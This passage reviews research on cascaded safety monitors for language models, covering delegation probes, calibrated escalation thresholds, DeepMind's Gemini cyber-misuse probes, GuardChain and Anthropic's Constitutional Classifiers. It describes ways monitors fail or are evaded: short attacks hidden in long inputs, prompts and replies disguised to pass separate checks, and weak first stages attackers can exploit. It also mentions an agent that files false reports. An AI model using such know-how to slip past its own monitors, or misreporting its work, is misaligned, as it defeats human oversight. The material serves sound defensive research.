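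The experiments used four of the six datasets and a much smaller guarded model, Llama-3.2-1B. The main judge was Gemma-3-27B. Two conversations show how the rules differ. Each came from a batch of 128, of which about 25 could be escalated.

| | Wrist MRI report | Damaging a car |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | low-stakes | high-stakes |
| Original probe's score | 0.051 | about 0 |
| Judge's score | about 1 | about 1 |
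| Delegation value | −0.95 | +1.00 |
| Rank by doubt, out of 128 | 24th | 100th |
| Routing by doubt | escalates | does not escalate |
| Routing by delegation probe | does not escalate | escalates |

The MRI report describes cysts and a partly torn ligament in a wrist. The original probe correctly scored it as low-stakes, at 0.051, but that was close enough to the batch median for the doubt rule to send it to the judge. The judge scored it as almost certainly high-stakes. Averaging the two scores gives about 0.53, which makes the verdict wrong if the cut-off is 0.5. The delegation probe estimated the value of a judge call at −0.66, far below the threshold of 0.39, so routing by that probe left the original verdict in place.

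In the other conversation, a user asks how best to damage someone's car, and the chatbot explains how to ruin a tyre. The original probe scored this as almost certainly low-stakes. When conversations were ranked by that probe's uncertainty, this one came 100th, so it was not sent to the judge. The delegation probe's estimate was above the threshold, so the conversation went to the judge, which corrected the error.

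The car example shows that a delegation probe can help correct a confident mistake. The MRI example is less clear because it depends on accepting the label, and a reader could reasonably call a torn ligament high-stakes. The delegation probe learns to predict when the judge will agree with the labels, which GPT-4o supplied here.

### Keeping to a budget or an error limit

A threshold that escalates 30% of one sample may escalate 34% of the next. Pona and colleagues choose the threshold λ with Learn-then-Test, a statistical procedure that tests each possible threshold on held-out data. The developer sets a budget, such as 30% of conversations, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 10%.

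The team used about 240 conversations to estimate how many conversations each of up to 100 thresholds would escalate and how well it would perform, then dropped any threshold that another beat. They tested the surviving thresholds one by one on the other 555 or so conversations, assuming that each threshold would exceed the budget unless the data made this implausible. For a 30% budget, a threshold passes if it escalates no more than about 152 of the 555 conversations, or 27%, which leaves a margin of three percentage points for luck.

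Testing many thresholds can make it more likely that an unsuitable one passes. To prevent this, the procedure tests them in order, starting with the one that escalates least, and stops at the first failure. The developer then uses whichever passing threshold performed best on the smaller set. When the team repeated the process on 500 random data splits, the chosen threshold exceeded a 30% budget in 3% to 4% of them, below the permitted 10%.

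The same procedure can guarantee a maximum error rate and then minimise judge calls. When the required accuracy was 80%, the thresholds it chose fell short in 5.6% of 500 trials, compared with 43.6% for thresholds chosen without a test because they looked accurate enough on the same data. However, the tested thresholds escalated 45.2% of conversations on average, compared with 20.8% for the untested ones, and no threshold passed the test in about a third of the trials.

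For rare harms, an accuracy guarantee is almost worthless: the monitor in the file-tidying example would satisfy one of 99%. The developer would need to limit the miss rate instead, which requires known harmful cases. Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases needed to certify a limit α on false alarms with a failure chance δ:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5% takes 59 cases with no errors, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Likewise, certifying a miss rate below 5% takes at least 59 known harmful cases, none of them missed. The 1% audit in the file-tidying example finds 1.8 harms a day, so it would need about a month to collect that many. The sample would include only harms that the judge can recognise.

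These guarantees also depend on future traffic resembling the calibration data. Gao set thresholds to limit false alarms to 10% on a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, but the rate on the test cases was 18.7% to 20.0%. Real traffic can differ from test data, and Kramár and colleagues note that probes struggle with long texts and many-turn conversations.

### The gains from a better escalation signal

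With a budget of 35% and the strong judge, Pona and colleagues' method outperformed routing by doubt by 4.0 AUROC points (hundredths on the 0-to-1 scale) and 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. Nearly all of this gain came from the delegation probe. When the team used the probe's estimates to fill a fixed quota in each batch, without a calibrated threshold, the gains were 3.8 and 2.8 points.

The gains were larger with a weak judge, Llama-3.2-1B, which was less accurate overall than the original probe. At the same budget, AUROC was 4.4 points higher and accuracy 6.6 points higher than with routing by doubt. Even when the budget allowed 80% of conversations to go to the judge, the calibrated system sent only about 35%, because further calls did not improve its results, whereas a quota would have sent the full 80%. This ability to stop early may be the most useful part of the method for a developer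 whose judge is good at some subjects and bad at others.

These are small tests. Half of the 1,586 test conversations went into choosing the threshold, which left 793 for measuring performance. A difference of 2.8 percentage points in accuracy is therefore about 22 conversations. Half of the conversations, or about 400, were low-stakes, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean four false alarms. A test of this size gives little evidence about the very low false-positive rates that developers need in production.

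The comparison also gave the delegation probe an advantage. The team trained it on 1,380 labelled conversations from the four datasets they used for testing, but trained the original probe only on the artificial texts. A developer with such labels could use them to improve the original probe instead. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments on the larger Llama model, 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any language-model monitor they tested. A fairer baseline would be the original probe retrained on the 1,380 conversations.

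### Calibrated escalation through a chain of judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had earlier applied calibrated thresholds to a chain of language models that judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The cheapest model, Mistral-7B, gives a verdict if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and, if GPT-3.5 is also unsure, to GPT-4. If GPT-4 is not confident enough either, the system gives no verdict.

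To measure each judge's confidence, the team showed it examples of several people's preferences, one person at a time, and asked it to predict the verdict each time. Confidence was low if the predictions differed. The team then set a threshold for each judge with a test similar to the one in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, using 500 labelled pairs in the main experiments.

On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the team required 85% agreement with human preferences. The chain met this target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits and used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of its verdicts. Using the judges' stated confidence unadjusted, with a threshold of 0.85 throughout, met the target in only 0.3% of splits. The guarantee also held in more than 90% of splits when the test answers came from different chatbots than the calibration answers, though this was a fairly mild change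 because the task and the website stayed the same.

The chain reached its target partly by giving no verdict on 36.8% of the pairs. A researcher comparing chatbots can leave those pairs out, but a monitor can't skip exchanges. At the same rate, a monitor that processed 100,000 exchanges a day would leave 36,800 for people to review. With five predictions per judge to measure confidence, the chain cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one prediction per judge, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still gave a verdict on 60.9% of pairs.

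Unlike the delegation probe, the chain escalates only when a judge lacks confidence, so a confident mistake by Mistral-7B is final. Jung and colleagues limit the average rate of such mistakes, but the limit would still hold if all of them concerned one rare kind of harm.

### Blind spots that nobody has labelled

The delegation probe might find a kind of harm that no labelled example had revealed. It reads the same activations as the original probe but has its own weights, so it can use information that the original probe ignores, as it presumably did with the car. But it can't separate cases with identical activations, and it may not be able to use every difference between activations. A linear delegation probe with the two features from the file-tidying example would fail just as the monitor there does.

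The delegation probe also learns only from the labels it gets. If the labeller lacks the concept too, its labels can train the probe not to escalate harmful cases. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly labels a dangerous conversation as low-stakes, the original probe scores it at 0.05 and the judge correctly scores it at 0.95. The delegation value is then 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90, and training makes the delegation probe less likely to escalate similar conversations.

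Pona and colleagues did not test unfamiliar kinds of conversation. They left out the mental-health posts and the multilingual attacks, the two datasets that McKenzie and colleagues had kept entirely out of development. Part of the delegation probe's gain may come from recognising which dataset a conversation belongs to. At a 20% budget with the strong judge, the probe escalated 31.8% of the chatbot requests, where the judge helped most on average, and 7.5% of the tool-use conversations, where it helped least. Routing by doubt escalated 11.4% of the chatbot requests and 35.3% of the tool-use conversations. Within the chatbot requests, the two rules escalated cases with about the same average delegation value.

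In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) at Microsoft test the claim more directly. They trained models on 12 datasets of harmful requests, attacks and harmless text to predict when a guard model's verdict is wrong, then tested them on a thirteenth, holding out each dataset in turn. The cheap version, a small neural network that reads a numerical summary of the text, caught 29% to 49% of the errors, depending on the guard model. GPT-5.4, given ten examples, caught 57% to 73%, but it costs as much as a judge because it has to read every case.

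Some knowledge of a monitor's errors therefore carries over to new data, though a predictor that takes little compute misses at least half of them. The stated probabilities carried over worse, and for the models that gave any, they differed from the actual rate of correct verdicts by at least 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using these probabilities to rank cases, not to estimate how often the guard model is right.

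Results on medical images are less encouraging. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compares two learned rules with five uncertainty measures for deciding which eye scans to send to a doctor. One learned rule mostly sent scans that showed glaucoma, whether or not the classifier had recognised the disease. On scans with added noise, the same rule tended to send those the classifier had got right. Most of the uncertainty measures did better on scans without added noise, but only two of the five still worked properly on noisy ones. The study covers one disease and two learned rules, and neither rule is a delegation probe, but it shows that a learned rule can pick up its own shortcut.

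A learned rule can also rate unfamiliar cases as safe. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental predictions, warns that a model trained to predict errors may give low estimates for a river it has not seen. The study's system therefore measures how far each case lies from the training data. If the distance is greater than for 95% of the training cases, the system sets the chance of error at 50%, so it sends the case for review whenever an error would cost more than twice as much as the review. A developer could add the same check to a delegation probe. It would help with a new language or type of document, but not with the file-tidying agent's false reports, which look just like honest ones.

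Finding such cases requires labeling conversations that neither probe would escalate. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* treats this as a search with a limited number of labels, split between cases that resemble known confident errors and regions of the data that nobody has examined. A random audit also reaches those regions.

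## Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse of Gemini

Google DeepMind worked mainly on the monitor itself, whereas a delegation probe compensates for a weak monitor by choosing better cases for the judge. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google then deployed on public versions of Gemini. Some of the team's probes missed nearly every attack in long texts, although the activations contained enough information to find almost all of them.

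### Attacks that resemble ordinary work

The same AI skills help both defenders and intruders, a problem that the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes as "dual-use risks". A monitor for cyber misuse can therefore mistake two kinds of harmless request for misuse. Security staff and students ask about attacks, such as how intruders broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and programmers send code that sometimes resembles attack code. Coding requests are far more common than security questions, so even a very low false-positive rate on them can produce most of the false alarms.

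Kramár and colleagues reflected this in the weighted error score they used to set thresholds and compare monitors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a security question that resembles an attack. The choice of weights strongly affects both how many attacks a monitor misses and how it ranks against others. When missed attacks counted a fifth as much, the probe design that the team later selected missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%, and its error score went from worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash's to better.

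Using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge instead of Flash reduced one kind of error and increased the other. Pro flagged 6.7% of the harmless security questions, less than half of Flash's rate, but it missed 16% of the short attacks, nearly twice as many as Flash. None of the eight other written instructions the team tried for the judges reduced both kinds of error.

### How a long text hides a short attack

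Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several software projects. To test long inputs, the team combined short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful inputs, the request came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. An invented example shows why. Suppose a probe gives every token a score and flags a text if the average is above 0. A short request has ten harmful tokens that score +6 and ten neutral ones that score −2. The average is

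(10 × 6 − 10 × 2) / 20 = 2

so the probe flags it. If the same ten harmful tokens appear in a text of 10,000 tokens, the average is

(10 × 6 − 9,990 × 2) / 10,000 = −1.992

while harmless code of the same length averages −2. On the scale from 0 to 1, both come to 0.12. No usable threshold separates them, and a rule that escalates uncertain cases will treat them alike.

The team's MultiMax design takes the maximum instead:

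score = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · yₜ)

Here yₜ is the list of activations at token t after a small neural network has processed them. Each h is a "head" with its own learned weights vₕ, so different heads can respond to different signs of an attack. The probe takes the highest token score from each head and adds these scores together. With one head, the example scores +6 in both the short and the long text.

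Taking a maximum causes more false alarms, because the maximum can only rise as a text gets longer. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A request of 100 tokens then has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, but a text of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The team set its thresholds on short inputs, where this problem is almost undetectable. One MultiMax probe flagged 7.8% of the long harmless inputs, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%.

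For further experiments, the team chose a compromise that slides a window of ten tokens along the text, takes a weighted average within each window and uses the highest result. A stray token then affects the score less. With equal weights, one token at +6 among nine at −2 averages −1.2, while the ten harmful tokens in a row still average +6.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
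|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An earlier Anthropic design, which takes the maximum of a running average, missed 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of the long harmless inputs. Language models can also do poorly on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is smaller and cheaper than Flash, missed 55% of the long attacks.

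The attention probe can give most of its weight to a short harmful passage, and it learned to do so once the team trained it on long inputs, but that training took 22 times as much computation. The window design performs about as well after training only on short texts. The team also ran an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The two that the team took from it are similar to the window design, and both use maximums.

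### Was the concept missing?

The linear and MultiMax probes used activations from the same layer of the same model, and neither was trained on long inputs. Yet the linear probe missed nearly all the long attacks, while the MultiMax probe missed almost none. The guarded model's activations therefore contained the information needed to detect these attacks, but averaging lost it. In the notation of the worked example, averaging made φ(x) nearly the same for code with and without an attack, whereas φ(x) differed clearly when the probe could use single tokens.

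More capable features or examples of new harms would not have fixed this fault. A developer can easily check for it by inserting known attacks into long harmless texts and seeing whether the probe's scores change. If they hardly change, a likely cause is the way the probe combines tokens.

Even with a maximum, the selected probe flagged 6.7% of the harmless security questions. It also missed 26% of the conversations in which a harmful purpose emerged over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. Taking a maximum is good for finding a single strongly suspicious passage, which these conversations may not contain. Another possible reason is that only 41 of about 3,200 training texts were multi-turn attacks.

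### Familiar harms in unfamiliar surroundings

The team used different kinds of data for training, for setting thresholds and for testing:

| Stage | Harmless examples | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | short ordinary requests, security questions, multi-turn conversations | short and multi-turn |
| Setting thresholds | short ordinary requests without coding | short |
| Testing | short coding requests, security questions, multi-turn conversations, long code | short, multi-turn, long, and reworded to avoid detection |

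No prompt appeared in more than one stage, and the ordinary traffic for testing came from a different Google product than the training traffic. The team removed long attacks that contained requests from the training data, which left 436 of 2,147. These precautions make the results more credible than those from a test on a random slice of the training data. A developer who had tested only on short inputs would have thought the averaging probe was adequate.

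Still, the long attacks contain the kinds of request that the probes learned from short examples. The study shows that a probe can recognise a kind of harm it was trained on when it appears in a longer input, which is easier than recognising a kind absent from its training examples. Every monitor also remained vulnerable to determined adversaries.

### Trusting the probe at both extremes

The team then combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe's classification is final when its score is above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and Flash classifies the requests in between. Unlike escalation by distance from the median, this works on one request at a time. The range sent to Flash can also extend further on one side than the other, which makes sense when false alarms and missed attacks are not equally harmful.

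To find the best pair of thresholds, the researchers start with Flash deciding every case. They then move the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring cases to the probe, always choosing the end that adds the least error per Flash call saved. Some of these changes reduce the error because the probe is right where Flash is wrong, so the error is lowest when Flash decides only some of the cases.

At its best point, the cascade deferred about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower error score than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The 8% figure is hard to reconcile with that cost, because if all calls cost the same, deferring 8% of cases would cost about one-twelfth as much as using Flash for everything. An appendix puts the deferred share at about 3%, which fits the cost better.

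The improvement over Flash is uncertain because the error bars are wide and most of them overlap. The team also picked the best point using the test data, which tends to overstate a result. The evidence for the cost saving is much stronger. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models, so almost all of the cascade's cost depends on how many cases it defers.

The probe decides nearly every case because so few go to Flash. In a cascade with the averaging probe, most long attacks would score about the same as ordinary code, so the cascade could send them to Flash only by also sending much of that code. Improving the probe therefore also improves the selection of cases for Flash. The weighted error score doesn't show how many of the remaining misses are attacks that the better probe confidently scored as harmless.

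Two later accounts of Google's safeguards are less specific and give no error rates for the probes in service. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis of Google's documentation for a later model, reports that the model reached the company's alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not its critical level, and that mitigations remain active. According to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*, Google strengthened its classifiers after observing misuse.

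### Adding terms for difficult prompts

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, strengthen the cheap stage without adding a second model. They start with a linear probe and add terms that multiply activations together:

score = σ(b + w · z + Σᵣ λᵣ (uᵣ · z)² + …)

Here z is the average of the activations over all tokens, and λᵣ and uᵣ are learned weights. The squared terms represent pairs of activations, the cubed terms represent groups of three, and so on up to groups of five. The team trains the linear part first, freezes its weights and then trains each further set of terms in turn, so the sum is usable at any stage. The system stops adding terms once the probability of harm falls outside an uncertain range, such as 10% to 90%, so only difficult prompts need the later terms.

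The products can express the "exactly one" rule that the linear monitor could not express in the file-tidying example, because d + m − 2dm equals 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1, and 0 otherwise. But the linear part gives every exchange in that example a 0.2% chance of harm, so a probe that can stop early would classify each one as harmless before calculating any product. A developer who suspects such a combination should calculate the extra terms for all traffic. This adds little computation, since each additional set needs only 64 more weighted sums.

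On WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, the full version scored between 0.04 and 1.35 F1 points higher than the linear probe for four guarded models. F1, given here on a scale of 100, combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. The version that stops early often did about as well as the full one, with little more computation than a linear probe. The small gains suggest that few prompts in this collection depend on combinations that a linear probe can't express. The method first averages over all tokens, so it would probably also miss short attacks in long texts.

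### Classifiers that make different mistakes

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardChain, a system that combines different types of classifier to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. GuardChain first checks a prompt against fixed text patterns. The next stage is LightGBM, a classifier that works mainly from the frequency of words and short strings of characters. If LightGBM's score is between 0.35 and 0.65, the prompt goes to Mamba-130M, a small neural network.

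The argument for this arrangement is that the two types of classifier make different mistakes. On familiar data, Mamba and a support vector machine based on word frequencies shared only 23% of their errors. In principle, each could correct most of the other's mistakes.

Mamba can correct only the mistakes that reach it. On familiar data, 1.9% of prompts reached it. GuardChain's F1 was 0.911 (on a scale of 0 to 1), lower than the 0.968 for LightGBM alone. Nearly all of this drop appeared even when the team ran the pattern check and LightGBM without Mamba.

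The problem was much worse on unfamiliar data. The team trained LightGBM on four public collections and tested it on five others, which contained 3,196 attacks. The first two stages missed 2,307 of them, or 72%. Escalation recovered 397 of these, so LightGBM must have been unsure about those, although Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 as confident mistakes. Their reason is that the classifier gives almost no weight to words it did not see in training. Almost all of the 1,910 attacks that escalation did not recover probably were confident mistakes, since Mamba caught 97.5% of the attacks when it read every prompt.

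Mamba's result is weaker than it looks, because Mamba also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test and its training data apparently included prompts from all nine collections. In an appendix, a version of LightGBM that seems to have had the same training advantage reached an F1 of 0.991 on this test, compared with 0.412 for the version trained on four collections. The difference between the two stages may therefore be due more to the training examples than to the type of classifier.

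A developer could make better use of the 23% figure by running both classifiers on all traffic and sending a case to a judge whenever they disagree. By Majhi and colleagues' estimates, running the support vector machine and Mamba together would cost about $7 per million requests. If 23% is the share of all misclassified prompts that both got wrong, the two disagreed on about 300 of the 5,924 familiar test prompts (5%). The judge would receive 77% of the errors, including those that one classifier made with complete confidence. It would not receive the prompts that both got wrong, which could be a much larger share of the errors on unfamiliar attacks.

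## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: escalating whatever looks suspicious

Anthropic also combines two kinds of classifier that make different mistakes, and it has paid outsiders to try to defeat the combination. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a written "constitution" that defines allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples that language models write based on this document.

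The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. It added 23% to the computation needed to run the guarded model and refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the January 2026 version, which refuses 0.05% and needs less than 4% of the computation of the older design. Anthropic achieved these reductions by first letting the classifier read each reply together with its prompt, then putting monitors that need less computation in front of it.

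### Reading the reply together with the prompt

Further tests of the older design showed that attackers could make a prompt and its reply each look harmless when read separately. These disguises also made the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers were worried by the difference between the two attacks because it suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

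The reply classifier was missing information found only in the prompt. A reply such as "use the second one and double the quantity" could be about a cake or a poison.

Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply in context as the model writes it, a batch of tokens at a time, and can stop the reply partway. The researchers used the classifier they had trained on prompts and gave it the replies as well. This required no special training, apparently because the classifier had already learned the concept and only needed to see the text.

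To compare the designs, Anthropic offered up to tens of thousands of dollars for attacks that extracted answers to eight questions about such weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a rebuilt version of the older design, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier.

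That is less than half the older design's rate per query, but the numbers are small. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. Four of the 13 attacks on the older design worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. An improvement is plausible because the exchange classifier receives everything that the older pair received separately, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

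The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers. It used a version of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, to read the replies, whereas the older pair used an even smaller model.

### Why the first stage can raise many false alarms

To save compute, the researchers put a lightweight classifier in front of the compute-intensive one. The lightweight classifier makes more mistakes, but a false alarm does little damage if it only triggers a second check.

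Anthropic ran the latest version on live traffic throughout December 2025 without letting it block anything. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Refusing every exchange the first stage escalated would have produced about 110 times as many refusals as refusing only those the whole system flagged.

Suppose a cheap classifier catches 70% of attacks when it flags 0.1% of harmless traffic, and 98% when it flags 10%. If it were the only monitor, the developer would have to use the 0.1% setting, because refusing a tenth of harmless requests would be unacceptable, and it would miss 30% of attacks. As a first stage, it can use the 10% setting and pass whatever it flags to a second stage. If the second stage catches 95% of the attacks it receives, the two stages together catch 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, of all attacks.

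The developer therefore chooses the first threshold using known attacks. In its first cascade, Anthropic set the threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of the attacks its own testers had collected. Unlike confidence-based deferral, such as Google DeepMind's two-threshold cascade, this rule also escalates cases with the highest scores, so a microbiologist's harmless question still gets a second reading if it scores very high. This adds few second readings, since very high scores are rare in ordinary traffic.

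### What each stage costs

The cost of a two-stage cascade is C = c₁ + f · c₂, as given earlier. In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, then

C = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.433

and the first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77% of the total. It is the cheaper model, but it reads everything.

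Escalating fewer cases would therefore have saved little. Halving the escalated share to 5% lowers total compute by 12%, while halving the first stage's compute lowers it by 38%. The first stage uses more compute than the second whenever c₁/c₂ is greater than the escalated share f. In the opening section's example, the second stage used more because the first monitor needed almost no compute.

The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient second-stage model accounts for a factor of 3. That leaves about 1.8 for the cascade, less than the 2.3 the formula gives. Most of the saving therefore came from better models and software rather than from routing.

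Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five worked on all eight questions. However, experts outside the reward programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find attacks that worked on all eight. Failing to find such an attack in a reward programme is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### A probe as the first stage

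Since the first stage used most of the money, the researchers replaced it with an activation probe, which adds almost no computation. With c₁ close to zero, the formula becomes

C ≈ f · c₂ = 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

which is about 8 times less than 0.433. Together with the earlier factor of 5.4, this gives the reported reduction of about 40 times compared with the single exchange classifier. Almost the entire cost now lies in the second stage, so halving the escalated share would nearly halve the bill.

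The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training pulls the probe towards a score of 0.5 for the shared paragraph, because half of the examples that contain it have the label "harmful". The researchers avoided this by giving each position t in the text its own weight in training:

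weight of position t ∝ exp(z̄ₜ / τ)

z̄ₜ is the probe's raw score, before conversion to a value between 0 and 1, averaged over the last 16 tokens. The constant τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can give the shared paragraph a low score without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, as it should, because one alarm is enough to stop a reply. The averaging keeps a single odd token from raising an alarm, like the ten-token windows in Google DeepMind's probe.

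On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a classifier a third of that size. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which would be a serious fault in a monitor that refused flagged requests directly.

The second stage corrects many of these errors without ignoring the probe. It combines the raw scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier:

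z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the system blocks an exchange when z is above 0. If the probe's raw score is +2, the classifier can clear the exchange with a score below −2.4, which corresponds to a probability of harm under about 8%. If the probe's score is +6, the classifier's score must be below −7.3, a probability under 0.07%. The classifier can therefore easily overrule a mildly positive probe score but hardly ever a very high one, so at the top of the range the system behaves much as if the probe decided alone.

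The two complement each other because their scores are less closely correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to measure the result, which biases the result in the combination's favor, although equal weights did almost as well. The probe was trained on labels from another Constitutional Classifier, so the probe and the classifier it is paired with could both miss a harm that the constitution doesn't describe.

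### How much safer and less intrusive the new version is

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that worked on all eight questions.

| System | Computation (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply read separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
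| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

At the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.75 vulnerabilities, so finding one isn't clear evidence of improvement. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards since the first comparison. Still, the new system appears to be roughly as hard to break while using about one-fortieth of the compute, which is valuable to a developer.

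Most of the drop in refusals does not come from the cascade. The 0.38% comes from the original 2025 system, and when the researchers rebuilt that design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The final system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier did, although the measurements come from different periods and the systems guarded different models.

As with security staff, we can learn little about the specialists most affected, in this case biologists, from an average over all traffic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later attempt to help them. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. According to Anthropic, the new classifier stops far fewer harmless biology requests and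 still generally reacts to harmful ones. The earlier classifier missed the distinction because it lacked labels that drew it, and Anthropic supplied them by adding the distinction to the constitution.

### When a cascade beats its strongest member

Before building the 2026 system, Anthropic compared the performance and compute use of possible first stages. Cunningham and colleagues tested small separate classifiers, probes, and a copy of the guarded model's last layer retrained to recognise requests about biological weapons. The retrained layer reuses all the computation of the layers before it. It slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used about a quarter as much compute as the guarded model. When used as the first stage, the retrained layer and the best probe each reduced the cascade's compute more than tenfold without much loss of performance.

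At some settings, the cascade did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, even though it did not average the two scores, probably because the classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose the strong classifier alone is run on 100,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, and it flags 1,000 of the harmless prompts and 95 of the harmful ones. Now put a weak classifier in front that forwards 10% of the harmless prompts and 99% of the harmful ones. If the errors are independent, only 100 of the 1,000 false alarms remain, and the cascade still catches 94 attacks. The developer can then lower the strong classifier's threshold to catch more than 95 attacks with fewer than 1,000 false alarms. If the weak classifier also flagged the same 1,000 harmless prompts, they would all reach the strong classifier and the cascade would gain nothing.

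When the first stage's threshold was too high, the study's cascade could perform worse than the weak classifier alone, because it treated everything the first stage did not escalate as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues suggested adding the first stage's score to the second's, and the 2026 system does this.

The gain also depends on a fixed set of test prompts. The strong classifier never receives the prompts that the weak one clears. Cunningham and colleagues therefore warn that even a small drop in the first stage's quality on ordinary data could give attackers a significant advantage, if they find that stage easier to fool than the second. In the example, the weak classifier missed one attack in a hundred. Someone who finds out what that attack had in common with harmless prompts can use it every time, so the 99% detection rate would not apply to their attacks.

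The cost study did not measure this risk, because its attack prompts came from people who had been trying to defeat other classifiers. In the 1,736 hours of testing in 2026, people did try to get past the whole system, including the new probe. Their limited success is reassuring about the probe, at least for the kind of weapons questions they were asked to pursue.

A cascade also delays some answers. A small classifier can read the prompt while the guarded model processes it, so the reply doesn't have to start late. During the reply, a probe can score each token as the model produces it, but a separate classifier lags by at least one pass through its own network. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, about 19 in 20 exchanges avoid the second stage's delay.

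### 133 million exchanges without the classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that its biology classifiers had not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, a failure unrelated to thresholds. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

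The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Nobody could have found a suspicious exchange later without going back to the original transcripts.

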